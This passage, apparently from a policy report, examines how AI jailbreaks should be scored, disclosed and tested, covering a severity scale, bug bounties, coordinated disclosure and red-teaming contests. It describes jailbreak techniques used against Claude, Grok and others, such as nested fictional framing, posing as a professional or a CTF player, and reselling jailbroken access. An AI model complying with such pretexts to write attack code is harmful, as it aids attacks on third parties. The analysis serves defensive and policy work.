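| Ease of weaponization | An ordinary request was enough, but turning the output into scripts took manual work in several steps | Middling |
| Discoverability | Programmers make such requests every day, and the press soon published the method | Full |

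Because the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, the lowest rating. The approach would get this rating even if it were easy to use and known to everyone, which is correct if Fable 5 gave attackers no capability they didn't already have.

The result therefore depends on the first row, capability gain. If somebody showed that the technique also led Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can find, capability gain could be near the top of its range, and full marks for discoverability would make the result worse. Moussouris offered her claim that nobody could fix the problem as a reason for leaving the model alone, but in that case it would be a reason for raising the level. According to Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts, the Amazon report contains no evidence of such an ability. But someone who accepts every published fact about the report could still worry about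 what the technique might do on harder code, and reasonably want a test before settling on zero.

The scale is much better suited to measuring what one jailbreak adds to other available tools than to judging how much danger the industry's models create together. If several developers release models that help with the same task, each can cite the others to justify a low score for a jailbreak of its own model. Each score would be correct, because blocking any one model would achieve little, but attackers would still have the help. Weak safeguards at one company can also lower the score of a jailbreak at another.

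It also matters who does the scoring. The AI Frontiers article on jailbreak disclosure, co-written by Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of even its findings. A common scale should narrow such arguments, because both sides would have to say which measure they disagree about. It won't end them while the developer knows the most about a model and has the most to lose from a high score. Even if both sides agreed on a score, the government would still have to decide how high a score justifies taking a model off the market.

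### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy.

These correspond closely to Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization, so the Forum kept the core of the draft and what it drew from CVSS. Ferreira's headline doesn't mention discoverability, but a headline is weak evidence that the Forum dropped it or made it part of another measure. The Forum would have a reason to treat it separately, because the other measures change slowly, while discoverability can go from the lowest score to the highest in an afternoon if someone posts the technique online. CVSS handles the same problem by leaving the availability of attack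 code out of a flaw's base score and letting assessors adjust for it afterwards. But a developer deciding whether to wake its engineers at night needs to know whether the technique is already public.

The clearest effect of involving the Frontier Model Forum is to bring in more companies. Its executive director testified to lawmakers that it is an industry-supported non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them were already named as backers of Anthropic's draft, so the Forum adds Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI matters most because its models are among those Anthropic used to show that Fable 5 gave no special help. A scale that both Anthropic and OpenAI accept would make such comparisons harder to dismiss as one company's excuse.

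Neither xAI, which made Grok 4.5, nor Moonshot is a member of the Forum. Developers outside the Forum could still adopt the scale, but a shared standard would be most useful for the models with the weakest safeguards, and Grok 4.5 was one of the two models that failed FAR.AI's test.

### A new route for reports

When the controls ended, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its earlier bounties concentrated on universal jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. The new programme covers hacking, and the announcement doesn't restrict it to universal jailbreaks or mention a reward. Tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt are out of scope because Anthropic publishes those prompts.

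Fable 5's wide margin guarantees many reports of minor jailbreaks, and the severity scale should help Anthropic find the few that matter. Anthropic plans to have a team monitor the main submission channels around the clock. For the most severe class, it plans to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks.

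Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. Quartz (2026) also reported that the company will give designated government partners more early access to future models that are a major advance. These commitments address a weakness exposed in June, when officials received Amazon's findings without an agreed way to compare them with what other models could do. Anthropic was making that comparison after the government had decided to act.

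A reporting form alone would probably not have prevented the withdrawal. Anthropic had Amazon's report by the day of the order and had already shown it to Moussouris. The two sides disagreed about what the report meant, and Anthropic, the company under suspicion, argued that it meant very little. Independent testing by CAISI before a decision would have given officials a source they had more reason to trust. Submission is also voluntary, and some skilled jailbreakers may keep their findings to themselves, as Pliny did with a technique after the episode.

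## Publishing, reporting or withholding a jailbreak

Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonymous jailbreaker who helped launch RedTeam Arena, has posted jailbreaks openly for years. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny named a jailbreak of Claude Opus as a favourite, partly because it was universal. But on 24 July 2026 Pliny announced a technique that supposedly worked on all major models, and said it would stay private for a disclosure period.

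A disclosure period gives developers time to build a defence before the method becomes public. It makes more sense for this technique than for most of Pliny's earlier ones, because a technique that works on every major model, unlike a jailbreak that affects only one company, would give attackers a choice of targets until the last developer had dealt with it.

No developer or outside tester appears to have confirmed Pliny's claim about the technique's reach. The claim could mean that the technique gets one forbidden answer from each model, which would be useful but not very surprising. It could also mean that the technique is a universal jailbreak for every model. That would be a major discovery, since FAR.AI's testers had found no universal jailbreak that month for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The technique does not appear to have become public by 5 December, 134 days after the announcement.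 The developers may still be working on it, Pliny may have extended the period, or the technique may have turned out weaker than it first looked.

Security researchers can support a claim like this without giving the method away. Sophos' *Microsoft researcher found Apple 0-day in March, didn't report it* explains how Saar Amar did so in 2021 by tweeting a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Constructing a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so a researcher who posts a hash and later produces the matching file must have had that file when they posted it. A hash would show that Pliny had written a particular prompt by July, but somebody independent would still have to test whether the prompt worked on each model.

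### What publishing achieves

Publishing a jailbreak lets other people check it and learn from it. Shen and colleagues could test OpenAI's November 2023 update because users had posted hundreds of jailbreaks. OpenAI could have run the same test privately, but it would have had little reason to announce that small changes in wording defeated its new safeguard.

Publicity can also push a company to act. The first widely shared GPT-4 jailbreak was based on an idea from Vaibhav Kumar, who, according to Albert, had tried to contact OpenAI about it weeks before the tweet that made it famous. GPT-4 had been out for only two days when the tweet appeared, so Kumar had presumably tested the idea on an earlier model. His message had no visible effect, but his prompts stopped working soon after he gave them to Vice. OpenAI may already have been preparing a fix, but the order of events supports the view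 that companies respond faster to bad publicity than to private reports.

A recent case from ordinary software may not show whether publicity helps to get flaws fixed. The company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic that connects AI assistants to other systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had named publicly, while many of those it had reported privately were still waiting for fixes. However, researchers often wait for a fix before naming a flaw, so the five may have been named publicly because developers had already fixed them.

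Users also learn from a published jailbreak what a model's safeguards can't do. A hospital that plans to offer patients a chatbot has good reason to find out how easily people can misuse it. A screenshot of a forbidden answer might be enough, but screenshots are easy to fake. If the prompt is published, the hospital can check for itself, but everyone else can use the prompt too.

Albert argued for publishing prompt-based jailbreaks without telling OpenAI first because he did not think they were "in any way on the same level" as an exploit that might expose ChatGPT users' private information. He said people should always report that kind of exploit confidentially.

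*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes a clear example of the second kind. On 25 July 2026, the day after Pliny's announcement, the researchers combined two critical software flaws to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. One flaw was in an image-decoding program and affected OpenAI's discussion forum, and the other was in the company's login system. The accounts gave the researchers access to OpenAI's internal code, which they proved without reading anything sensitive by proposing a change to the code. They waited 50 days before publishing.

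If they had posted the method on the first day, a stranger could have used it to take over other people's accounts, and the owners could not have protected themselves. Few jailbreaks in 2023 created a comparable risk, since most only gave a forbidden answer to the person who had asked for it. Albert told VentureBeat that people were overplaying the risks of GPT-4.

His distinction was reasonable for those models, but it is harder to defend for a model that can break into computers. If someone jailbreaks such a model and uses it to rob a company, the victims are the company and its customers, just as with a conventional software flaw. The harm third parties could suffer before the jailbreak is fixed is what matters, and for some jailbreaks that is now a lot.

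### How software developers handle disclosure

Coordinated disclosure usually begins with a private report to the developer. The developer reproduces the fault and releases a fix, and the researcher then publishes the details. The fault often gets a number in a public catalogue so that security teams can refer to it unambiguously. To keep the developer from postponing the work indefinitely, researchers commonly set a deadline after which they publish whether or not a fix is ready.

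The deadline can be much shorter if attackers already know about the flaw. Beer (2023), writing for Google's Project Zero, describes how Google and Amnesty International discovered attackers using a chain of iPhone flaws to target people through malicious links. Google gave Apple a seven-day deadline. On 7 April 2023, Apple released iOS 16.4.1, which fixed two numbered flaws, and Beer published a detailed analysis that October. By then, iPhone owners could check the version number to see whether they had the fix.

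A jailbreak rarely has such a clear end point. Albert told VentureBeat that developers were usually slow to fix jailbreaks, and that most stopped working because of further fine-tuning or a new model. Fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks he had catalogued for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 worked on GPT-4. A researcher could therefore wait for the next model instead of a patch, but that model might be months away and still have the weakness.

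It is also unclear when a developer has finished repairing a jailbreak. Suppose a technique works on 90% of attempts and a repair reduces this to 2%. The developer could fairly call that a great improvement, but if the remaining successes are random, an attacker who tries 50 times still has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A stricter classifier would reduce the rate further but produce more false positives. The researcher and the developer may therefore disagree about whether the technique is fixed, even if they agree on every measurement.

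Software researchers sometimes find flaws that nobody can repair. On 18 June 2026 the security company Paradigm Shift published working attack code for a flaw in the first code that runs when certain older iPhones start (*Introducing usbliter8*, 2026). Apple cannot change that code after it makes the chip, so delaying publication would not have allowed time for a fix. The company said it published the attack code to document the real-world effect of such flaws and help people understand them, and it advised affected users to move to newer hardware.

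Whether to publish a flaw that has no patch also depends on how widely it can be exploited and whether the possible victims can protect themselves. The iPhone attack works through the USB connection, which limits how many phones one person can attack, and an owner who knows about it can buy a new phone. But anyone with an account can use a published jailbreak from anywhere. If it helps with hacking, the possible victims may never hear about it, and replacing their own chatbot would not protect them.

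### A jailbreak that went through the process

In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has long handled software flaws affecting several companies, coordinated the disclosure of two jailbreaks. According to its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the first affected eight companies' chatbots and the second affected seven, and almost the same wording worked on all of them. David Kuszmar had reported the first, a kind of fictional framing he named Inception.

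The centre notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, which gave most of the companies 50 days' warning but X only 17.

According to the note, various companies had made statements and changed their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. The centre listed the other six companies' status as unknown and noted that it had received nothing from them. Companies may have replied through other channels, but readers of the note can't tell which ones fixed what, and they can't check a version number as an iPhone owner could.

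DeepSeek replied that the finding was "a traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its model's protections in general. A company that sees jailbreaks as a normal weakness to reduce over time has no particular fix to announce and no deadline to meet. The centre recorded DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak, although the centre's own description lists DeepSeek among the affected companies.

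The secrecy may not have protected much. In March 2023, Albert publicised two GPT-4 jailbreaks that placed one fictional scene inside another, and compared them to the film *Inception*. These were not necessarily the same prompts as Kuszmar's, but they shared the basic idea, so developers had known about it for two years before the 50 days began.

Kuszmar (2026) wrote about his findings again in July, in an *IEEE Spectrum* article titled *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*. He argued that his exploits worked on nearly all the major language models, and called for slower deployment, more openness and large-scale safety research. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Kuszmar had identified seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and that Anthropic marked both as resolved. A few days before Anthropic went public in November, he tried Inception again and found that the same prompts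 still worked. He said Anthropic had not answered his reports.

The story is credited to a "newsbot" and rests on the researcher's account, so it needs confirmation. If he is right, Claude was vulnerable about 20 months after the CERT Coordination Center first notified Anthropic. This could have happened without anyone lying. Anthropic may have fixed the model that was current at the time, then released another with the same weakness. Software developers guard against this by rerunning tests for old faults on every new version. The centre also rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, so Anthropic may have decided that its classifiers for more dangerous subjects mattered more. Neither explanation would justify marking a report as resolved and then not checking it.

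This example is discouraging for someone like Pliny, because Kuszmar used an established intermediary and gave most companies seven weeks, yet he and the public learned little about what the companies had done. A disclosure period is easier to justify when the developer confirms it received the report and says which models it tested.

### What criminals have used

Publishing a jailbreak carries the obvious risk that criminals will use it. The best-documented recent case concerns Trim, a Russian-speaking cybercriminal. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research on him by the security company Cato Networks. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six methods for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards, including familiar ones such as posing as a legitimate professional and softening a refused request before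 trying again.

By 21 June Trim was offering AI Pentest Checker on the same forum. It scanned websites for weaknesses with 14 conventional tools, used a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 to examine the most serious findings, and had GLM-5, a Chinese model, write the report. Trim promised results in under ten minutes and offered free access to the first 50 testers. On 24 July, the same day as Pliny's announcement, *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) reported that other cybercriminals had begun testing and spreading Trim's method of bypassing Claude's restrictions.

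Published material played a part in this, but the evidence doesn't point to jailbreaks from hobbyists or researchers. Trim published a tutorial, another forum member confirmed that its methods worked, and others then used them. Open communities of jailbreakers work the same way, except that these members wanted to attack people. Trim also claimed to have based the prompt for Claude on a leaked system prompt from Fable 5. Cato thinks that knowing exactly what a system prompt says helps attackers write inputs that avoid each of its rules.

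But a system prompt is not a jailbreak, and Anthropic publishes Claude's, so the leak may have given Trim little that was new. Mascellino names no source for the leak and doesn't connect the six methods to prompts by Pliny or anyone else outside the forum. Trim could still have learned from public jailbreaks without saying so, since posing as a professional is one of the oldest jailbreaking ideas.

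It is also hard to know how much the jailbreak added. The 14 scanning tools work without Claude, and Anthropic lets Opus find many ordinary software flaws without a jailbreak. Trim, who claimed that one of the methods succeeded 90% of the time, was building a reputation on the forum. Cato's finding that criminals wanted to sell and use such a tool is worrying, but Mascellino reports no break-in that depended on it.

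Securitricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) summarises evidence that several independent attackers got language models to write working attack code by describing the task as a hacking competition or legitimate research, then used the code against five real applications. Investigators recognised the false description because it also appeared in parts of the attack that the model had written, such as passwords.

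Several attackers used much the same pretext. They might have copied it from each other, but many people would also think of it on their own, as they would the plain claims of permission in Cisco Talos's logs. Keeping clever jailbreaks secret would not stop people from using a lie that anyone can invent, and developers do not need researchers to tell them about it.

Some criminals buy jailbroken access instead of writing prompts themselves. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals in August 2026. It appeared in Google's search results and had five price levels. Researchers at ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Customers of a business like this don't have to find new jailbreaks when old ones are patched. The business can use published jailbreaks, but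 it also earns enough from working ones to look for its own, which it has good reason to keep private.

These cases suggest that published prompts are one source of criminal jailbreaks, but perhaps not the most important one. They do not show that publication is harmless. Investigators see the prompts that criminals used but rarely learn where they came from, since copying a prompt from social media leaves no record. The cases may also be atypical, because they come from security companies, which find the attackers who make mistakes or advertise.

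### When delay helps

A simple calculation shows when publishing might reduce harm anyway. Let n be the number of people misusing a technique and t the number of days until a repair. If misuse is roughly constant from day to day, the total is

$$n \times t$$

Measured in person-days of use, publishing a jailbreak reduces misuse only if it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it increases the number of users. In a hypothetical case, 20 criminals have found a jailbreak privately, and a confidential report leads to a repair in 90 days, which gives them 1,800 person-days of use. If publishing raises the number of users to 500 but makes the developer fix it in three days, the total is 1,500. If the repair takes ten days, the total is 5,000. If the developer never repairs it, publication can only increase misuse.

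This counts against publishing a technique like the one Pliny described. If it works on every major model, the developers won't all fix it on the same day, and criminals can move to whichever model is still vulnerable. Trim's tutorial already recommended other models for requests that Claude refused. Publication is also most likely to speed up repairs at companies that worry about their reputation, and those may not be the ones with the weakest safeguards.

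Because jailbreaks can transfer between models, the risk of publishing one is hard to predict. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast from September 2026, discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that transferred directly to leading ones. A student who posts a jailbreak for an obscure open model may therefore unknowingly be posting one for a much more capable model. But transfer also weakens the case for secrecy, because a criminal can search for techniques on a downloaded model, where no company monitors use, and then try the best ones elsewhere.

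Skilled attackers can sometimes find a new jailbreak quickly. CNAS notes that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Withholding a technique does little to stop a group that skilled, but it helps more against people who can only copy other people's jailbreaks, and they are probably far more numerous. Whether this justifies delaying publication depends mainly on what the jailbreak unlocks. Secrecy has very little benefit if the jailbreak only produces an insulting poem, but it could matter a great deal if it keeps a few hundred unskilled people from getting help with a serious cyberattack for some months.

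A researcher can also publish less than the full prompt. CNAS proposes rating a jailbreak partly by its "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it, and distinguishes an openly published technique from an openly published prompt. Someone who reads about a technique still has to turn it into a working prompt. Publishing the general idea and a success rate would teach defenders and other researchers a good deal, but users couldn't check the claim as easily, so a trusted tester would have to confirm it.

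CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to provide this kind of confirmation. The agencies would receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and variants of them, and test these on models across the industry before authorising public disclosure. This would address two of the problems in Kuszmar's case, because a researcher would make only one report and someone other than the developer would check the repair. But a government that authorises disclosure may also delay it for political reasons or to hide an embarrassing failure, and the dispute over Fable 5 gives companies and researchers reason to worry about this. A deadline after which researchers may publish without approval would reduce the danger, though the government would probably refuse a deadline for the most serious jailbreaks.

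### Kovařík's alternative

In *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public* (2023), Vojta Kovařík suggested that companies permit jailbreaking, perhaps after a registration simple enough that people would bother with it. He noted that jailbreakers were already testing released models for the public, but often in breach of the terms of use and with nobody keeping track of the results.

Companies should also state publicly what their models will not do. Ideally, a company could promise that its model will never produce a particular kind of output, but Kovařík thought companies could honestly promise only to try very hard to prevent it. Even that promise would make failures easier to interpret, because outsiders could show that a model had done something its developer had tried to prevent.

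It is hard to choose what a published jailbreak should demonstrate. Kovařík didn't want to produce illegal material, and an academic who published racist jokes from a chatbot might lose their job. If the chatbot merely swore at its programmers, nobody would be impressed. He therefore proposed harmless substitute targets. A company could announce that its model will never write stories about Victorian England and invite everyone to prove it wrong. For the general public, he suggested a more embarrassing target, a picture of the company's chief executive kissing an elephant.

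A company could cheat by adding a filter for elephants, so Kovařík set conditions for a good surrogate. The company should put the same effort into defending it as into defending its other targets. It should be about as difficult to defend as real targets, and success on it should correlate with success on other targets. Particular swear words would be a poor surrogate because a simple filter can catch them.

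An independent organisation would run the testing platform and publish the results, after removing anything harmful, because a company that judged its own failures would have a conflict of interest. Testers could keep their methods secret from the company by revealing only the model's answer, or by showing that answer to trusted people who could vouch for it.

This last proposal is almost the reverse of coordinated disclosure, which gives the method to the company and keeps it from the public. Kovařík believed that training methods such as RLHF could not prevent an AI catastrophe, and he wanted to test whether companies could control their models. If every tester hands over their method, the company can patch each one and appear to be making progress. Because it has far more resources than the testers, it will always win that contest. Withholding the methods would show whether the safeguards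 can resist an attack that the company hasn't seen.

Keeping a jailbreak method secret from the company makes sense when measuring robustness, for the same reason that teachers don't hand out an exam in advance. But it leaves the fault in place while the model is in use, and the company can't prepare for the method if somebody tries to use it for harm. One compromise would be to give the company the methods after the test, as contest organisers already do.

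A commenter on the post objected that surrogate targets would have companies "pretend that certain issues are safety issues". In computer security, people first identify real threats and then defend against them. On this view, jailbreakers were already putting too much effort into scenarios that threatened nobody, and invented targets would take up even more of their effort. Kovařík replied that a company that can ensure its model never says one thing is better able to ensure it never says another. He agreed that the choice of surrogate mattered and pointed to his conditions.

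Later safeguards have weakened his reply, which is strongest when one training process produces refusals on all subjects, as was mostly the case in 2023. Anthropic now trains classifiers on particular dangers, so a model might freely write stories about Victorian England and still be very hard to jailbreak for help with chemical weapons. A company could build a similar classifier for a harmless subject and invite attacks on it. This would test the method but not the actual classifier that protects the public, which might have its own flaws. Surrogates are therefore more useful for comparing methods of defence than for judging whether a model is safe to release.

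Another commenter proposed asking for drug or bomb recipes, which are real targets but usually no worse than what an internet search would turn up. Kovařík admitted he sometimes did this, but thought such answers embarrassed companies less because they could point out that the information was already available. He wondered whether a target has to be harmful to be embarrassing, although the elephant example was some evidence that it doesn't.

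In a third exchange, the commenter doubted that companies would slow down because somebody had jailbroken their models, and Kovařík agreed. He expected the pressure to come from outside, once a visible record of failures had cast doubt on the companies' assurances. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is an example of such pressure, though it followed a private report to officials and concerned a jailbreak that many experts considered minor. Visible results can pressure a company for good or bad reasons, so somebody also has to judge how serious each failure is.

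### Legal protection for testers

Kovařík admitted that he did not know how to put his ideas into practice. Shayne Longpre and colleagues gave part of the answer in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argued that companies' terms of service, written to stop misuse, also discourage people who test models in good faith. To find out whether a model will give dangerous advice, a researcher has to ask for it, which may break the rules. Some researchers feared that companies would close their accounts or sue them. Companies did offer access programmes, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because companies choose the testers and can favour friendly ones.

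They asked companies for a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow reasonable disclosure rules. The technical one protects researchers' accounts, for example by letting an independent body such as a university approve researchers, or by giving people a fair way to appeal against a suspension. Account protection matters because careful testing involves many forbidden requests, and automated monitoring can lock researchers out well before any legal dispute begins.

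*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group that included experts in software security and law, extended the proposal from protecting researchers to handling their reports. It recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of engagement for testers, and company disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include a legal safe harbour. It also proposed shared infrastructure to pass a report to every company the flaw may affect. The CERT Coordination Center did this by hand for Kuszmar's jailbreak, and more than a month passed between the first and last notifications.

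The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would use it as cover. Trim's product had the name of a legitimate security tool, and the attackers that Securitricks describes also pretended to be doing research. If protection depends on good faith, its reliability depends on how well the company can check for it. Strict checks, however, exclude people without an employer or university to vouch for them. They would also be awkward for jailbreakers who use pseudonyms, such as Pliny, unless an intermediary can confirm their identity without revealing it to the company.

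A company can promise not to sue testers, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing a case or another company from suing over the same test. Complete protection would require a change in the law.

In 2026, companies still permit jailbreaking mostly as an exception. OpenAI's private campaigns can bar participants from publishing. Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 accepts reports, but that does not amount to general permission to publish them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives customers wider access for security work, has stricter rules on who may take part. According to *Why AI Will Audit Your Website But Not Attack It* (Jalloh, 2026), its red-team level is open only to organisations, not to individual researchers.

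Someone who runs a small website can therefore ask Claude to check their code for weaknesses, but can't have it attack the site to prove that a weakness is real. That programme controls what people may do with Claude, not whether they may jailbreak it, but an individual with a good reason to use a blocked ability has no approved way to get it and may be tempted to find a jailbreak. Restricting access to organisations is simpler for Anthropic, which can check a company's records more easily than a stranger's intentions, but it leaves out the hobbyists and students who found many of the early jailbreaks.

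## What contests fail to measure, and whether machines can replace the crowd

The most general criticism of red teaming is that it can reassure people without making a model much safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 104 research papers and six exercises with public reports, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and the 2023 DEF CON challenge. It argued that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

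Organisers often set vague goals, asking for harmful behaviour in general more often than for a specific danger. They released specific examples of what testers had found from only three of the six exercises, and didn't give the full cost of any. Companies weren't obliged to repair the faults. Testers found problems in all six exercises, but no developer withheld its model as a result, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the repairs were good enough.

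Developers' failure to withhold any model is weaker evidence that red teaming is theatre than it seems, because the problems may not have been bad enough to stop a release, and companies may have made repairs that they didn't describe. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledge that every exercise exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had apparently missed. Their criticism applies best to the claims that companies and governments base on red teaming. A team of employees has a conflict of interest and may never recommend cancelling a launch, while outside testers can recommend it but have no power to enforce it.

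The complaint about reporting applies less to open contests, which often publish data that companies keep private after internal tests. The organisers of HackAPrompt and the SaTML contest released their participants' attempts, so other people could check their conclusions. Researchers have also used published material to criticise red teaming, by reusing the instructions from past exercises or regrading old answers. Outsiders could not do this with a private bounty whose participants had signed non-disclosure agreements.

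But openness depends on the organiser. Only one of the six exercises, Anthropic's study of paid crowdworkers, has a full public set of attacks, and it wasn't an open contest. The DEF CON data left out the vendors' names, and Gray Swan held back most of its later attacks for safety. Publishing an attack doesn't oblige anyone to fix the fault, although it can help. Feffer and colleagues describe an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI responded only after the researchers who found it had published it, 90 days after they first told the company.

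### How instructions affect the results

A contest's findings also depend on what its organisers ask for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions varied in 13 ways, including whether they defined harm and their length, which ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

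The researchers then ran an experiment with AI attackers. They took the instructions from five exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five open models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, and another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

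| What varied in the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Named a broad kind of harm / a narrower type / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some individual results differ more than the averages do. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the open models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most specific ones 5.3%. A contest about one specific physical danger would have made the model look more than twice as safe as a contest about physical harm in general. For psychological harm, however, the most specific instructions worked best across the five models.

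The researchers conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. In their analysis, a typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of model by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21% respectively. However, three of the five models came from the same developer, Mistral. In Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt, attacks succeeded 38 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant, so the choice of model would probably matter much more in a contest with a wider range of models.

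The results for examples and definitions are less certain. Some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, so the difference in results may come from something else about those texts. AI attackers may also respond to instructions differently from people.

There is some evidence that people follow suggestions closely too. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people a card with six strategies for getting chatbots to express a stereotype. Of the participants' 82 attacks, 37 used the card's role-play strategy. Most people kept the card open as they worked, and only one looked up other techniques. The study had no group without a card, and some people would surely have tried role-play anyway. Still, an organiser who hands out examples should expect many attacks that resemble them.

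### Successes with useless answers

Wei and colleagues counted an on-topic answer as a successful jailbreak even if it was wrong. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model refuses, but it can exaggerate how much help an attacker gets. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, propose a stricter rule, under which an answer must be relevant and factually correct, put its steps in an order that works, and be complete enough to use. In their system, a language model splits an answer into steps, checks each one against web searches, checks the order and then scores the whole answer.

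They applied it to samples of answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. All the sampled answers described multi-step procedures. The system rejected 26 of 51 answers from one benchmark, 17 of 49 from another and 15 of 68 from a third, about a third of the answers from those three. It accepted all 77 answers from the fourth, whose labels Wu and colleagues consider higher quality.

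The rejections are disagreements between an AI judge and the original labels, and nobody independently established which was right. In another test, Wu and colleagues used 154 answers from models that had given deliberately false answers instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods accepted between 57% and 96% of these answers. The new system did better but still accepted 42%. On 262 answers with human labels, it was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.0% for a simpler existing judge. The new system also sometimes passed instructions too vague to follow. The true share of useless successes could therefore be higher or lower than a third.

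This problem mainly affects contests that ask for forbidden information. If the goal is to make an agent delete a calendar, a program can check whether the deletion happened. Anthropic's 2025 challenge partly dealt with the problem by requiring detailed answers, but some invited participants in the earlier test had earned points with long answers.

A wrong answer can also be important, because it shows that the model attempted the task, and its next answer might be right. Wu and colleagues accept that for some requests, such as those about weapons of mass destruction, any answer is a failure. An organiser could report both the share of requests that the model failed to refuse and the share that produced usable help. The extra checking costs about 20 cents an answer, which is affordable if the organiser checks only the successes.

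### What prizes reward

As HackAPrompt showed, a contest's scoring influences which attacks people look for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to hijack AI agents with prompt injections. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the prompt, so adding 1,000 tokens lowered the score by a fifth of the maximum. The shortest successful prompt on each challenge also won $200, which a competitor could take by finding a shorter one.

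The organisers wanted to keep people inventing, and the rule probably helped. But someone who wants to steal data has little reason to care how long a prompt is. Speed, which decided the top places in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, may matter just as little to a criminal who has months to work.

Limited time also encourages repetition. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that some testers with short sessions kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, which might leave harder subjects untested. None of the six exercises had given a crowd open-ended instructions together with plenty of time and resources. The researchers thought doing so might broaden the search, if experts helped evaluate the results.

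More time doesn't guarantee variety, though. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of data from Crucible, a free platform on which people attack language models to solve puzzles. Its 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles. One user made 37,698 of these (18%), while the median user made 18. About a quarter of all attempts went to a single puzzle, on which 0.03% succeeded. A large number of attempts may therefore reflect a few people's persistence with a few puzzles more than a broad search.

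In many of the puzzles, users had to extract a hidden string. This target is easy to score, but the Crucible data can't show whether it meets Kovařík's conditions for a good surrogate.

### People against machines

If repetition is useful, machines should be better at it than people. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations, studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to their developers, almost no attacks got through most of these defences. Automated attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

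The human contest covered five of the defences and ten models, which appeared under false names. In each challenge, an agent worked on a user's task while the participant tried to make it take a different, specified action. The organisers ran the same task with and without a defence, and participants didn't know when one was in place. The seven highest scorers shared $14,600, with $8,000 for first place.

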